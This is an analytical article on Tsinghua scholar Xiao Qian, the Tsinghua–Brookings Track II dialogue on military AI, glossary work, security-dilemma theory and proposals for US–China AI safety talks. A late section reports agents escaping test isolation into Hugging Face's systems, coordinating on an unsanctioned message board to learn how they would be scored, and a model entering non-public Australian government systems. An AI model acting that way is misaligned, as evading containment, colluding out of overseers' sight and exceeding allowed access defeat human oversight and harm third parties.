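# Xiao Qian on global AI governance and the US–China Track II dialogue on AI

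## Xiao Qian and the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

Xiao Qian (肖茜) is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She writes in Chinese and English about the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), the safety risks that China and the United States share, and the international rules that might limit those risks. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao has taken part since the first round, and her proposals to the two governments draw on it.

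### Xiao's career and CISS

Xiao was a diplomat before she worked on AI. According to her official CISS biography, *XIAO Qian*, she worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings at the embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2015 she moved to the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She joined Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped set up CISS and the university's Institute for AI International Governance, where she is vice dean. A different Xiao Qian (肖千), a career diplomat who became China's ambassador to Australia in 2022, appears more often in English-language news. Their names are spelled the same in Latin letters but written with different Chinese characters.

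According to a note in its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), CISS was founded on 7 November 2018 and aims, among other things, to advise decision-makers on policy. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. She once chaired the legislative committee for which Xiao had worked, according to the author's note to her essay in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*.

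The centre has close ties to the state. CISS describes itself on its home page as serving "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads its management committee. Most of its money comes from donations, according to its appeal *Support Us*. In the appeal, CISS also invites commissioned research and asks sponsors to help Chinese scholars "amplify China's voice". It names no clients there, so it is unclear how much of the commissioned work, if any, is for ministries.

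It does not follow that officials dictate what Xiao writes, but she tends to criticize Washington rather than Beijing. In her essay for the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and credits Beijing with repeated openness to dialogue, without asking Beijing for a comparable shift. She is a valuable first-hand source on what Chinese experts worry about, but her claims about what the Chinese government is willing to do need a second source.

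### How the dialogue works

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks bring together experts and former officials, and their agreements don't bind any government. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, takes part in a separate US–China series. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, he gave the usual reason for such meetings, which is that they allow candid discussion between countries that might not be able to have it officially.

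In the 2025 Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Xiao described the history of the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue. In July 2019, Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, a security conference, which included a special session on AI governance. Brookings then approached Fu Ying about a bilateral dialogue, and the first round took place that October. Fu founded the dialogue with John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings.

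Chris Meserole, who helped launch the project at Brookings, gave two reasons for it in the same webinar. First, there was much talk of an AI arms race in both capitals and little communication between them, so each side might misread the other's programmes and arm against a threat that did not exist. Second, he thought the history of nuclear weapons offered a precedent, because useful norms against their spread had developed between two powers first and reached other countries later.

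The two institutes agree on the venue, topics, format and participants, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), which Xiao wrote with the CISS fellow Zhu Rongsheng. They aim for two rounds a year and meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Both institutes invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. The dialogue has received funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024).

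By then the teams had met nine times, most recently in Munich that February. According to CISS (2026), more than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, also held in Munich, in February 2026. The teams had held no further rounds when the CISS collection appeared that June.

The tenth round took place on the Indonesian island of Bali in June 2024. According to CISS (2024), the participants spent one session going through 23 terms and another on the prospects of AI companies, with a speaker from the American developer Anthropic. They then discussed the official AI talks that had opened the month before, planned their own next phase, and worked in groups through a simulated crisis. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, gave a speech. The dialogue is unofficial in that nobody negotiates for a government, but some participants come from military institutions.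 Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, moderated the session on terms with a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University, and the Chinese team has included scholars from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

Meserole credited the dialogue's survival partly to discretion, since the teams published nothing for the first few years, and partly to dinners and side conversations. He also described an exercise from the early rounds in which each team wrote a memo setting out its understanding of a topic and circulated it in advance. The memos he found most useful dealt with how AI systems fail. If each side believes that the other is ignorant of those failures and will field unsafe weapons regardless, each has a reason to skip its own safety work in order to keep up. A competent memo from the other side undercuts that reasoning, but only among the people who read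 it. A professor's understanding of these failures is also weak evidence of how an army behaves.

### Invented crises and points of agreement

Real cases of military AI were scarce, so the teams invented scenarios. According to Xiao and Zhu, these covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them. She told the webinar that she built them around accidents and wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the country involved was China or the United States. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the differences revealing because each side had picked the dangers that worried it most.

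In one exercise from Shanahan's series, a faulty algorithm causes an imaginary country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. A former US official who took part told DefenseScoop that the players soon realized that, in a tense relationship, nobody would believe the country that called it an accident unless it had done a great deal beforehand to show how it tested its systems. General principles did not help the players with this problem.

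The Tsinghua and Brookings teams nonetheless agreed only on general principles, of which the Brookings account lists three. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the rules of distinction (only military targets may be attacked) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be out of proportion to the military gain). Second, these weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

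On conventional weapons, little of this was new. China had told a United Nations expert group in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must stay under human control and respect distinction and proportionality. A Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The experts established that the two official positions overlap, but they did not change either one. Xiao said in the webinar that she thought the project had met its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but she conceded that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited".

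### Did the teams agree on 25 terms?

The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, and the two institutes have described the work behind them differently. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 that the exchanges had "resulted in consensus on 25 terms". Brookings reported the same month that the teams had discussed six terms in Munich by comparing the definitions their governments' agencies had published, and had deliberately not sought a shared definition.

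Earlier documents help to reconcile the two. According to CISS, a working group on terminology first met by video on 10 August 2023. It met again in September, and CISS's report of that meeting (2023) called the 25 items "overlapping entries" and said the experts would keep discussing their interpretation, with the aim of producing a joint glossary. By April 2024, CISS's wording suggested closer agreement. Its interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), said that the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation", and three weeks later Xiao and Zhu wrote of consensus.

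The teams did not follow this with a joint glossary. Each released its own in August 2024, and the introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) calls the two "parallel" and says the definitions have no official standing. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and then each defined nine of them separately, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). "Consensus on 25 terms" therefore most likely means that the teams agreed on which words needed defining and heard each other's definitions. Xu (2025) nevertheless described a "shared glossary" in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In the webinar Xu was covering, Xiao herself spoke of a joint glossary as something still to achieve. She took encouragement from the five recognised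 nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after, by her count, ten years of difficult talks.

Dong, a member of the working group, defended the parallel format. She said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it was trying to find out why the two sides define the term differently. She considered this progress in itself, and the entries on autonomy support her view.

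The Brookings glossary defines autonomy as a system's ability to accomplish goals "independently, or with minimal supervision" in complex and unpredictable environments. Automation is "very similar" but narrower. For example, an autonomous aircraft finds its way through a battlefield, while automated subsystems keep it on route and stable. The two differ in degree, and having a human supervisor does not make a system less autonomous.

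The Chinese team distinguished autonomous from automatic systems differently. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), an autonomous control system makes its own decisions in an unstructured environment "without human intervention", while an automatic one follows a predetermined pattern. This is closer to a difference in kind, because it depends on whether the machine makes its own decisions.

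The American and Chinese definitions differ on a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by preset rules while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. The American definition counts it as an autonomous weapon because it covers any weapon that can select and engage targets once activated, even if an operator can override it. Under the Chinese definition, the gun seems merely automatic. It would also fall outside the class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that China proposes to prohibit. A weapon belongs to that class only if it is lethal, free of human control for its entire mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human prediction. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would restrict its signatories very little. An American official and a Chinese official could both endorse a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" with quite different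 ideas of what they had given up.

On human control, however, the Chinese position seems stricter. The Chinese authors note that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase, not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, including the moment before a strike. The American entry calls for informed human decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An operator could arguably meet these requirements when switching the weapon on. Under the Chinese reading, a human would have to approve each shot from the ship's gun, which would defeat its purpose. These differences would have stayed hidden if the teams had agreed only that humans must keep control.

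Xiao and Zhu also reported a remaining disagreement about how to tell autonomy from intelligence. It may have lasted because each team's glossary explains an "intelligent" weapon largely by its autonomy, so neither team has a separate test for intelligence.

### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts had already agreed on the same principle, and Brookings had published it seven months earlier. Kahl said in the 2025 webinar that the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, their funder, appeared to attribute the presidents' agreement to the publication of the glossary. That cannot be right as stated, because neither glossary has an entry on nuclear launch.

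Kahl's more careful version rests on the order of events, but there is some other evidence for it. The institutes could reach both governments through the official observers and the summary reports, and the Chinese team included former officers whose views would have some influence in China. Former officials also talk to their old colleagues. A participant in Shanahan's series described doing so over a beer, and claimed "with some degree of confidence" that without Track II, AI would not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. But that person spoke anonymously, about a different dialogue and an earlier summit, and had an interest in crediting Track II.

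Other facts weaken the link. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the experts did not need to persuade it. If the dialogue made a difference, it did so by influencing Beijing or by showing Washington that Beijing might agree. Several channels were also open at once. Besides Shanahan's series, the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosts one with a former Chinese ambassador to Washington on its team; Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) covers a session from February 2025. The idea could have come through any of these channels or through the diplomats who prepared the summit.

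Official diplomacy has certainly influenced the dialogue. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons by "building on the consensus" of the two presidents, according to CISS's report on the round (2025). In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow on the Chinese team, treats the Lima statement as a foundation for further Track II work, without claiming credit for it. He also says the statement left much unresolved. He argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so someone still has to work out which uses are acceptable.

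On this evidence, the dialogue probably helped make the principle familiar and safe to discuss. Showing that it did more would require either a dated report that an official used or an official's statement that the dialogue mattered.

### The dispute over Track II

Sceptics can point to other problems besides the thin evidence of influence. People outside government cannot commit their governments to anything. The two teams are not equally free to speak, and they start from different amounts of public material. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the American team was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, lists the unintended disclosure of capabilities among the possible harms. The former official in Shanahan's series assumed that someone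 at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but was untroubled because the point was to convey information to the other side.

Outsiders also have little to inspect. The CISS interim report ends its list of the Chinese team with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Track II dialogues can be more open than this. A series on the digital economy names its delegates and issues a joint text with recommendations, most recently the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Military AI is a more sensitive subject, which may justify the difference, but readers must take the participants' word for most of what happened.

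In July 2026, Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, put the sceptics' doubts to his colleague R. David Edelman in a podcast, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman, a technology-policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former US official, had just shared a stage with Xiao at a United Nations conference in Geneva. He conceded the sceptics' main point, that people in Track II are not the government and can never claim better access than those in Track I. But he said they can explore ideas before they become policies, with "total deniability" for both capitals. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. He said the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, but that the work requires only a shared interest in avoiding an accidental war.

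Xiao made a similar defence in the webinar, saying that governments may not be ready to discuss military AI directly, so scholars should go ahead and prepare.

The argument about time is the strongest part of Edelman's case, and the glossaries support it. Officials were unlikely to spend two years finding out that "autonomous" means different things in the two capitals, but any negotiator drafting a rule on autonomous weapons will need to know it. Deniability is a less certain benefit, because it lets officials ignore everything they hear as well as listen without risk, and outsiders cannot tell which they did. Hass called the progress of the past seven years "very jagged", with fruitless meetings and then sudden advances. That may well be accurate, but no run of fruitless meetings could disprove it.

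In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI. The experts had spent their two latest rounds discussing what it means to lose control of an AI system. If their distinctions appear in an official text, their influence will be much easier to trace than it was at Lima.

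## The security dilemma and military AI

The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Militaries also use AI in drones, sensors and command systems, and in 2025 four members of the Tsinghua and Brookings teams published an exchange about the crises these systems could set off. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposed a model of such crises, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao responded. In her reply (2025), which CISS posted under the same title on 18 November, Xiao explains why she thinks the two governments find it so hard to cooperate and what they should do first.

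### Sisson's model of a crisis

Sisson wanted a method for deciding which dangers two rival governments should tackle first. She separates governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. She defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through four phases.

The sequence begins with initiation, when a machine fails or a government uses one dangerously. The failure may be an error that engineers can identify, an error hidden inside an opaque model, or a signal distorted by natural causes. Dangerous uses include disrupting or destroying a rival's systems, whether on purpose, by accident or without authorization. In the action phase, the platform does something that another state can observe. The effect is the resulting harm to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase,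 the injured state contains the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it uses AI-enabled weapons, those can also fail, and the crisis may escalate.

The gap between initiation and action matters most for diplomacy. A software fault and an order to fire can look the same from outside, so the injured government has to guess which one occurred before it responds.

Sisson offers three ways to rank these dangers. The most familiar is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Sun adds that there is too little data on real failures in military settings. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of platform might cause a crisis. The count will be incomplete, because some scenarios cannot be foreseen, and it depends on how finely analysts divide them. Or governments could start with the technologies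 closest to deployment. Sun considers this the most practical method, but it relies on forecasts that need constant revision, and a technology that looks immature may suddenly come into use.

The methods can produce different agendas. Ranking risks by probability times seriousness might put AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis first, because the possible harm is so great. Ranking by maturity would probably put naval drones well ahead of it. Sisson concedes that there is no basis for trusting one method over another, but she does not accept this as an excuse for inaction. Sun would begin with mature systems and monitor emerging ones. This is sensible, but it does not settle how much attention an unlikely catastrophe deserves compared with a likely accident.

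### Xiao's diagnosis and her four steps

Xiao praises the model but thinks that rivalry stands in the way of the dialogue it calls for. She argues that both sides must first break free of the security dilemma, an idea the political scientist John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them must protect themselves, so each acquires power. This "renders the others more insecure and compels them to prepare for the worst", and each then needs still more power. All of them can end up less safe even if none wanted to attack.

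Xiao draws four features from Herz and finds each one in US–China competition over AI:

- **No higher authority.** No binding international treaty governs AI, and no institution has universal authority over it.
- **Suspicion about intentions.** American policymakers took China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, as a challenge to their leadership. China regards American export controls and investment screening as an effort to contain it.
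- **Competitive measures for self-protection.** Many countries are putting security ahead of trade and cooperation.
- **Less security for everyone.** She cites the Reagan National Defense Survey and the *Munich Security Report 2025* as evidence of widespread insecurity.

She concludes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward" and suggests four steps. The two countries should manage their competition and stop treating it as a struggle for existence, perhaps starting with a technical discussion of how to rank risks. They should agree on red lines, by which she means areas too sensitive for cooperation, and resist the temptation to keep widening them. Outside those areas, they should work together on AI safety. Finally, they should support AI capacity-building in developing countries and UN efforts to govern AI.

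Anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, explains little by itself. Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, treats it as a condition that permits a security dilemma, not as the direct cause. George Washington University (2012), in a summary of the theory, noted that the United States worries much less about Britain's nuclear arsenal than about a possible Iranian one, even though Britain and the United States also coexist under anarchy.

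Xiao's account of self-protection is weaker. In a security dilemma, each side's defences threaten the other as a side effect, but an export control that aims to slow China's progress hurts China on purpose. Washington says that its controls protect national security, so fear may still be the motive, but Xiao reports that Beijing sees them as a way to preserve American hegemony. If Beijing is right, the United States is seeking dominance rather than security, and the security dilemma is the wrong diagnosis. Xiao does not say that Beijing has misread American motives, even in part. Her evidence of general insecurity is also hard to tie to AI, since she mentions the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East in the same passage.

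She also finds a hint of the security dilemma in Sisson's remark that nobody can estimate the probability of a crisis. But the error rate of targeting software would be just as uncertain if the two countries were allies. She makes the connection better in her essay for Xiao and colleagues, where she warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. Mistrust affects what a government assumes when a system fails, though it does not make the system less predictable.

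### Do both sides want only security?

Qi Haotian of Peking University raises a more basic objection in the same collection. Qi argues that China and the United States both fear falling behind in military AI and could "win the race but lose security". Qi says this predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma and may be worse than one, because each side hopes to use the technology to change the status quo in its favour, not merely to preserve it. The Chinese edition, 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, says outright that the predicament is not a security dilemma.

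*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares two games, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer, but any of them may chase a rabbit instead for fear that the others will do so first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other's cooperation. Jervis only ranked the outcomes, so the points below, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, are illustrative. "Race" means an unrestrained build-up of military AI.

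| Outcome for one state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 3 |
| It races, its rival shows restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It shows restraint, its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. In the Stag Hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so racing is always better by one point.

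Xiao's argument assumes something like the Stag Hunt, in which the two governments would both choose restraint if they could trust each other. If Qi is right, they are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a government that fully trusted its rival to hold back would still race. Reassurance works by correcting a false fear, but here the fear would be partly justified. Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a "greedy" state is to deter it. Tang calls a confrontation between two states with malign intentions a "deadlock". Jervis points out that cooperation is still possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players expect to meet again indefinitely. It then depends on what each can gain or lose in later rounds.

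Qi does not prove the point about motives, however, because a state may seek superiority out of fear. Jervis's example is the British navy, which had to be large enough to protect shipping and therefore threatened any country with a coast. The two governments' motives are probably mixed and may differ by issue. They want different things over Taiwan, and reassurance will not remove that conflict. Neither would gain from a war started by a software fault, which is presumably why Qi still recommends talks on accidents.

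Some American critics go much further. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, argue that Beijing favours international arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat" and gain an advantage. If they are right, it would be dangerous for Washington to follow Xiao's call for a less hostile view of the rival. Their objection is strongest against limits on weapons that nobody can inspect, and much weaker against a procedure for reporting that a drone is out of control, which would leave both sides' weapons unchanged.

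### Trust or mutual interest

Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and not on trust, and Cold War history supports his point. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, when they were still adversaries. According to the Center for a New American Security's report *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies. It did not end them, and Soviet warships were still "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s.

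Jervis notes that states are also more likely to cooperate if the payoffs change, for example if being cheated does them less harm. If the worst score in the table rises from 1 to 1.5, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one third instead of one half. In practice, this means starting with agreements whose violation a government could survive. Trust is therefore not the only way out of the Stag Hunt, and Xiao's phrase "only viable path" is too strong.

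Her reasoning is also circular if taken literally, though she probably means something weaker that avoids this problem. Confidence-building measures are limited steps, such as advance notice of a military exercise, that make a rival's conduct easier to predict. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, lists better trust among their results. If governments had to trust each other before adopting such measures, they could not use them to create that trust. But Xiao asks only for "basic" trust and "incremental adjustments", and begins with cooperation in less sensitive areas. CNAS likewise finds that such measures tend to start where agreement is easy and expand from there.

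Xiao's proposed steps may not build much trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a formal model to show how states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided that trustworthy states will take greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Discussions of safety principles and aid to developing countries carry little risk. That makes them easy to begin, but also weak evidence of good faith, because a government that planned to exploit the other could join in too. An account of how a navy tests its targeting software would be better evidence, but it may well fall in the sensitive areas that Xiao would set aside.

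*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models a drawback of relying on mutual interest. In the model, one state strictly answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. Even a hostile rival then has good reason to cooperate, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. An agreement on drones might work for years without making either government trust the other. That would be enough to prevent accidents, but it would not fulfil Xiao's hope of ending the security dilemma.

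### Kahl's measures and two kinds of red line

None of Xiao's four steps specifies a weapon or military practice that should change. Kahl is more specific, and he starts with what he calls the "double-distinguishability" problem. AI software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may sit in civilian as well as military networks. Even among military platforms, an observer can hardly tell a drone that runs AI from one that does not. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to find out how a drone selects targets, they have to examine its software, which may also show them how to defeat it. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* describes this as a general tension in arms control, since an agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing the parties' weaknesses.

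Kahl therefore proposes rules for conduct and communication, which need less inspection than limits on weapons. The two militaries would agree on categories of failure and definitions of dangerous acts. They would exchange testing principles and process documents, but not code. They would announce exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, adopt standard procedures for reporting unintended effects, and verify that official messages are not AI-generated fakes. They would also pledge to require human approval for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, and not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

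The pledge on human approval is hard to check, because outsiders cannot see whether a person approved a shot. But most of Kahl's list would be useful whether Xiao or Qi is right about motives, because even a government determined to win the race needs to know whether a message from its rival is genuine.

Sun's reply is closer to Kahl's than to Xiao's. He wants advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. He also calls for red lines, but he means military applications of AI that all major powers would agree to ban, whereas Xiao means the limits of cooperation. AI in nuclear command could be too sensitive to discuss under Xiao's definition and the first candidate for a ban under Sun's. Negotiators who agreed to "establish red lines" without defining the term could disagree about whether to exclude such a subject from talks or negotiate a ban on it.

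Sun's version has Kahl's problem, because a ban on a type of software is hard to verify. By June 2026 he was more cautious. In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, he cites the difficulty of verification and advises the two countries to build on principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues".

### A drone fires on the wrong ship

Suppose an armed drone from one of the two countries is patrolling a disputed stretch of sea in peacetime. In the glare of a low sun, its software mistakes the other navy's supply ship for a missile boat, and the drone fires, killing four sailors.

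At initiation, the task is to prevent the error or catch it in time. Sun suggests logging cases where a system's decisions differ from what its operators expected, and they might already have learned from such a log that glare confused the software. Kahl's exchange of testing principles could prompt both navies to look for such faults. His pledge on human approval would help most, if the person had enough time and information to refuse. Sun warns that the human's role is little more than a formality in many systems supposedly under human control.

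In the action phase, the ship's crew see only a drone turning towards them. CNAS recommends extending existing US–China maritime agreements to uncrewed craft and creating a signal that one is out of control. The signal would help if the drone had lost its communications link, but it would do little here because software that misclassifies a ship with high confidence reports no fault. Advance notice of the deployment might at least have led the ship to keep its distance.

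Few of the proposals reduce the effect once the drone has fired. CNAS also suggests exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft, which could keep them out of busy waters, but the two navies would have to agree on the zones well in advance. Sisson's option of ranking dangers by harm to civilians could help them choose where to start.

In the response phase, the sailors' government has to decide whether someone ordered the attack. Qi proposes a channel used only to establish whether an AI anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would quickly exchange a few facts: when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how confident they are about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what they have done to contain it. They would leave blame for later. Kahl's checks on fake messages would protect this channel. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic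 Stability* also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement, under which the two militaries would share information about autonomous systems.

The drone's owner could still be lying about a malfunction, and the other side may not believe even a true account, as the players in Shanahan's exercise found. Grounding every drone with the same software would be more persuasive than an apology, because the owner would have to give up their patrols and the other side could see at least some of them stop.

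These measures help only if the other side answers the call. CNAS reported in 2024 that China had frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seemed to regard such links as a reward for less hostile behaviour. Xiao says, under her second step, that both sides should keep official channels open even in a crisis. This would be a change in Beijing's conduct, though she does not present it that way, and in the drone case it would matter more than her other proposals.

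## Shared AI risks and official US–China talks

Governments decide whether to answer each other's calls in a crisis, and in two 2026 articles Xiao argued that the US and China should settle this for civilian AI as well as for weapons. The first, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, May 2026), appeared as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, and the June CISS collection includes a version of it. The second, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, August 2026), appeared in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 31 August. By then Trump and Xi had agreed to official talks, but none had taken place.

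### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao starts with how an AI system can fail. It may issue a false warning, misclassify what it detects, or damage another country's networks without anyone ordering it to. As in Sisson's model, the injured government cannot see the cause and has little time. If it distrusts the country where the failure began, it may well assume an attack and retaliate. Xiao wrote in May that AI systems are becoming more autonomous and opaque, which may make it easier to mistake a failure for an attack.

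If she is right, both governments would benefit from a quick way to tell each other what has happened. She names no case in which an AI fault brought two governments close to retaliation, so the argument depends on how plausible that sequence is.

Xiao thinks the two governments are more ready for such talks than before, because both now treat AI safety as a strategic issue. As evidence, she cites an executive order and a memorandum that the Trump administration issued in June, and a July speech in which Xi said AI must always remain under human control. But taking the dangers of AI more seriously may also make each government trust the other's technology less. The American documents treat AI safety as a matter of national security, and Xiao herself reports that Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

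### Xiao's agenda

Xiao organizes her proposals around three categories from the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| Category | What Xiao proposes |
|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents at critical infrastructure; agreed categories of protected infrastructure; voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities; compatible watermarks and labels of origin; cooperation against deepfakes and fraud |
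| Malfunction of advanced systems | Closer views on evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification; a joint technical working group that meets regularly; safe venues for scientists |
| Systemic risks | Cooperation on protecting children and on the effects of AI on jobs, retraining and education |

Xiao limits the category to misuse "by nonstate actors", but the Chinese translation on the CISS website drops those words from the category's name. The restriction has a political advantage, since neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have better tools. But it leaves out the espionage, sabotage and influence campaigns that governments run themselves, which Washington and Beijing fear most from each other. It is also unclear whether the category covers hackers whose links to a government are disputed.

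Her own measures go beyond the restriction. Terrorists will not follow a voluntary list of forbidden cyber activities or respect two governments' declaration that a power station is protected, so such rules are useful mainly as limits on states. She also names biological misuse as a starting point but proposes no measure specific to it.

Her proposals on malfunctions follow most directly from her premise. If the two countries classify incidents the same way, each is more likely to understand the other's warnings. She also wants researchers to be able to compare methods without fearing that doing so will restrict their future travel or damage their institutions' reputations, though she does not say which government's rules they fear.

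Xiao considers systemic risks the least sensitive category and the easiest one for showing goodwill. Discussing them may keep officials meeting when they can agree on little else. But a shared policy on children's use of chatbots would not help officials tell a malfunction from an attack, and easy subjects could displace the ones that prompted the talks.

Military AI is missing from the August proposals. In May, Xiao had suggested exploring confidence-building measures for both military AI and cyber stability.

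### The break-in at Hugging Face

Xiao illustrates the danger with an incident from July 2026. By her account, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. She concludes that autonomous agents are becoming more capable and that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly.

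METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators would score them.

Xiao's phrase "an OpenAI agent" therefore badly understates the incident, but correcting it strengthens her premise. A defender who found hundreds of coordinated intruders would have good reason to suspect a hostile state, and would be unlikely to guess that they were trying to find out how a test was marked.

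The incident gives weaker support to her conclusion about cooperation. METR's findings on the agents' conduct are not evidence of what the Z.ai model did. Even if the model helped as she describes, anyone can download an open model and run it without contacting its developer, let alone the Chinese government.

Another incident is closer to the situation she fears because it involved a foreign government's system. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were involved. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government, but China might have reacted differently to the same intrusion.

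### Contact points and the "expertise-authority gap"

In both incidents, the people best placed to explain what the models had done worked for OpenAI, not the US government. Xiao calls this general problem the "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis.

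She would therefore start small, by having the relevant agencies in each country designate emergency contacts. Both governments are still building their AI safety institutions, so officials connected by an elaborate crisis mechanism might not understand what they were told. Each agency could name a contact fairly quickly, and the two sides could add procedures as they gained experience.

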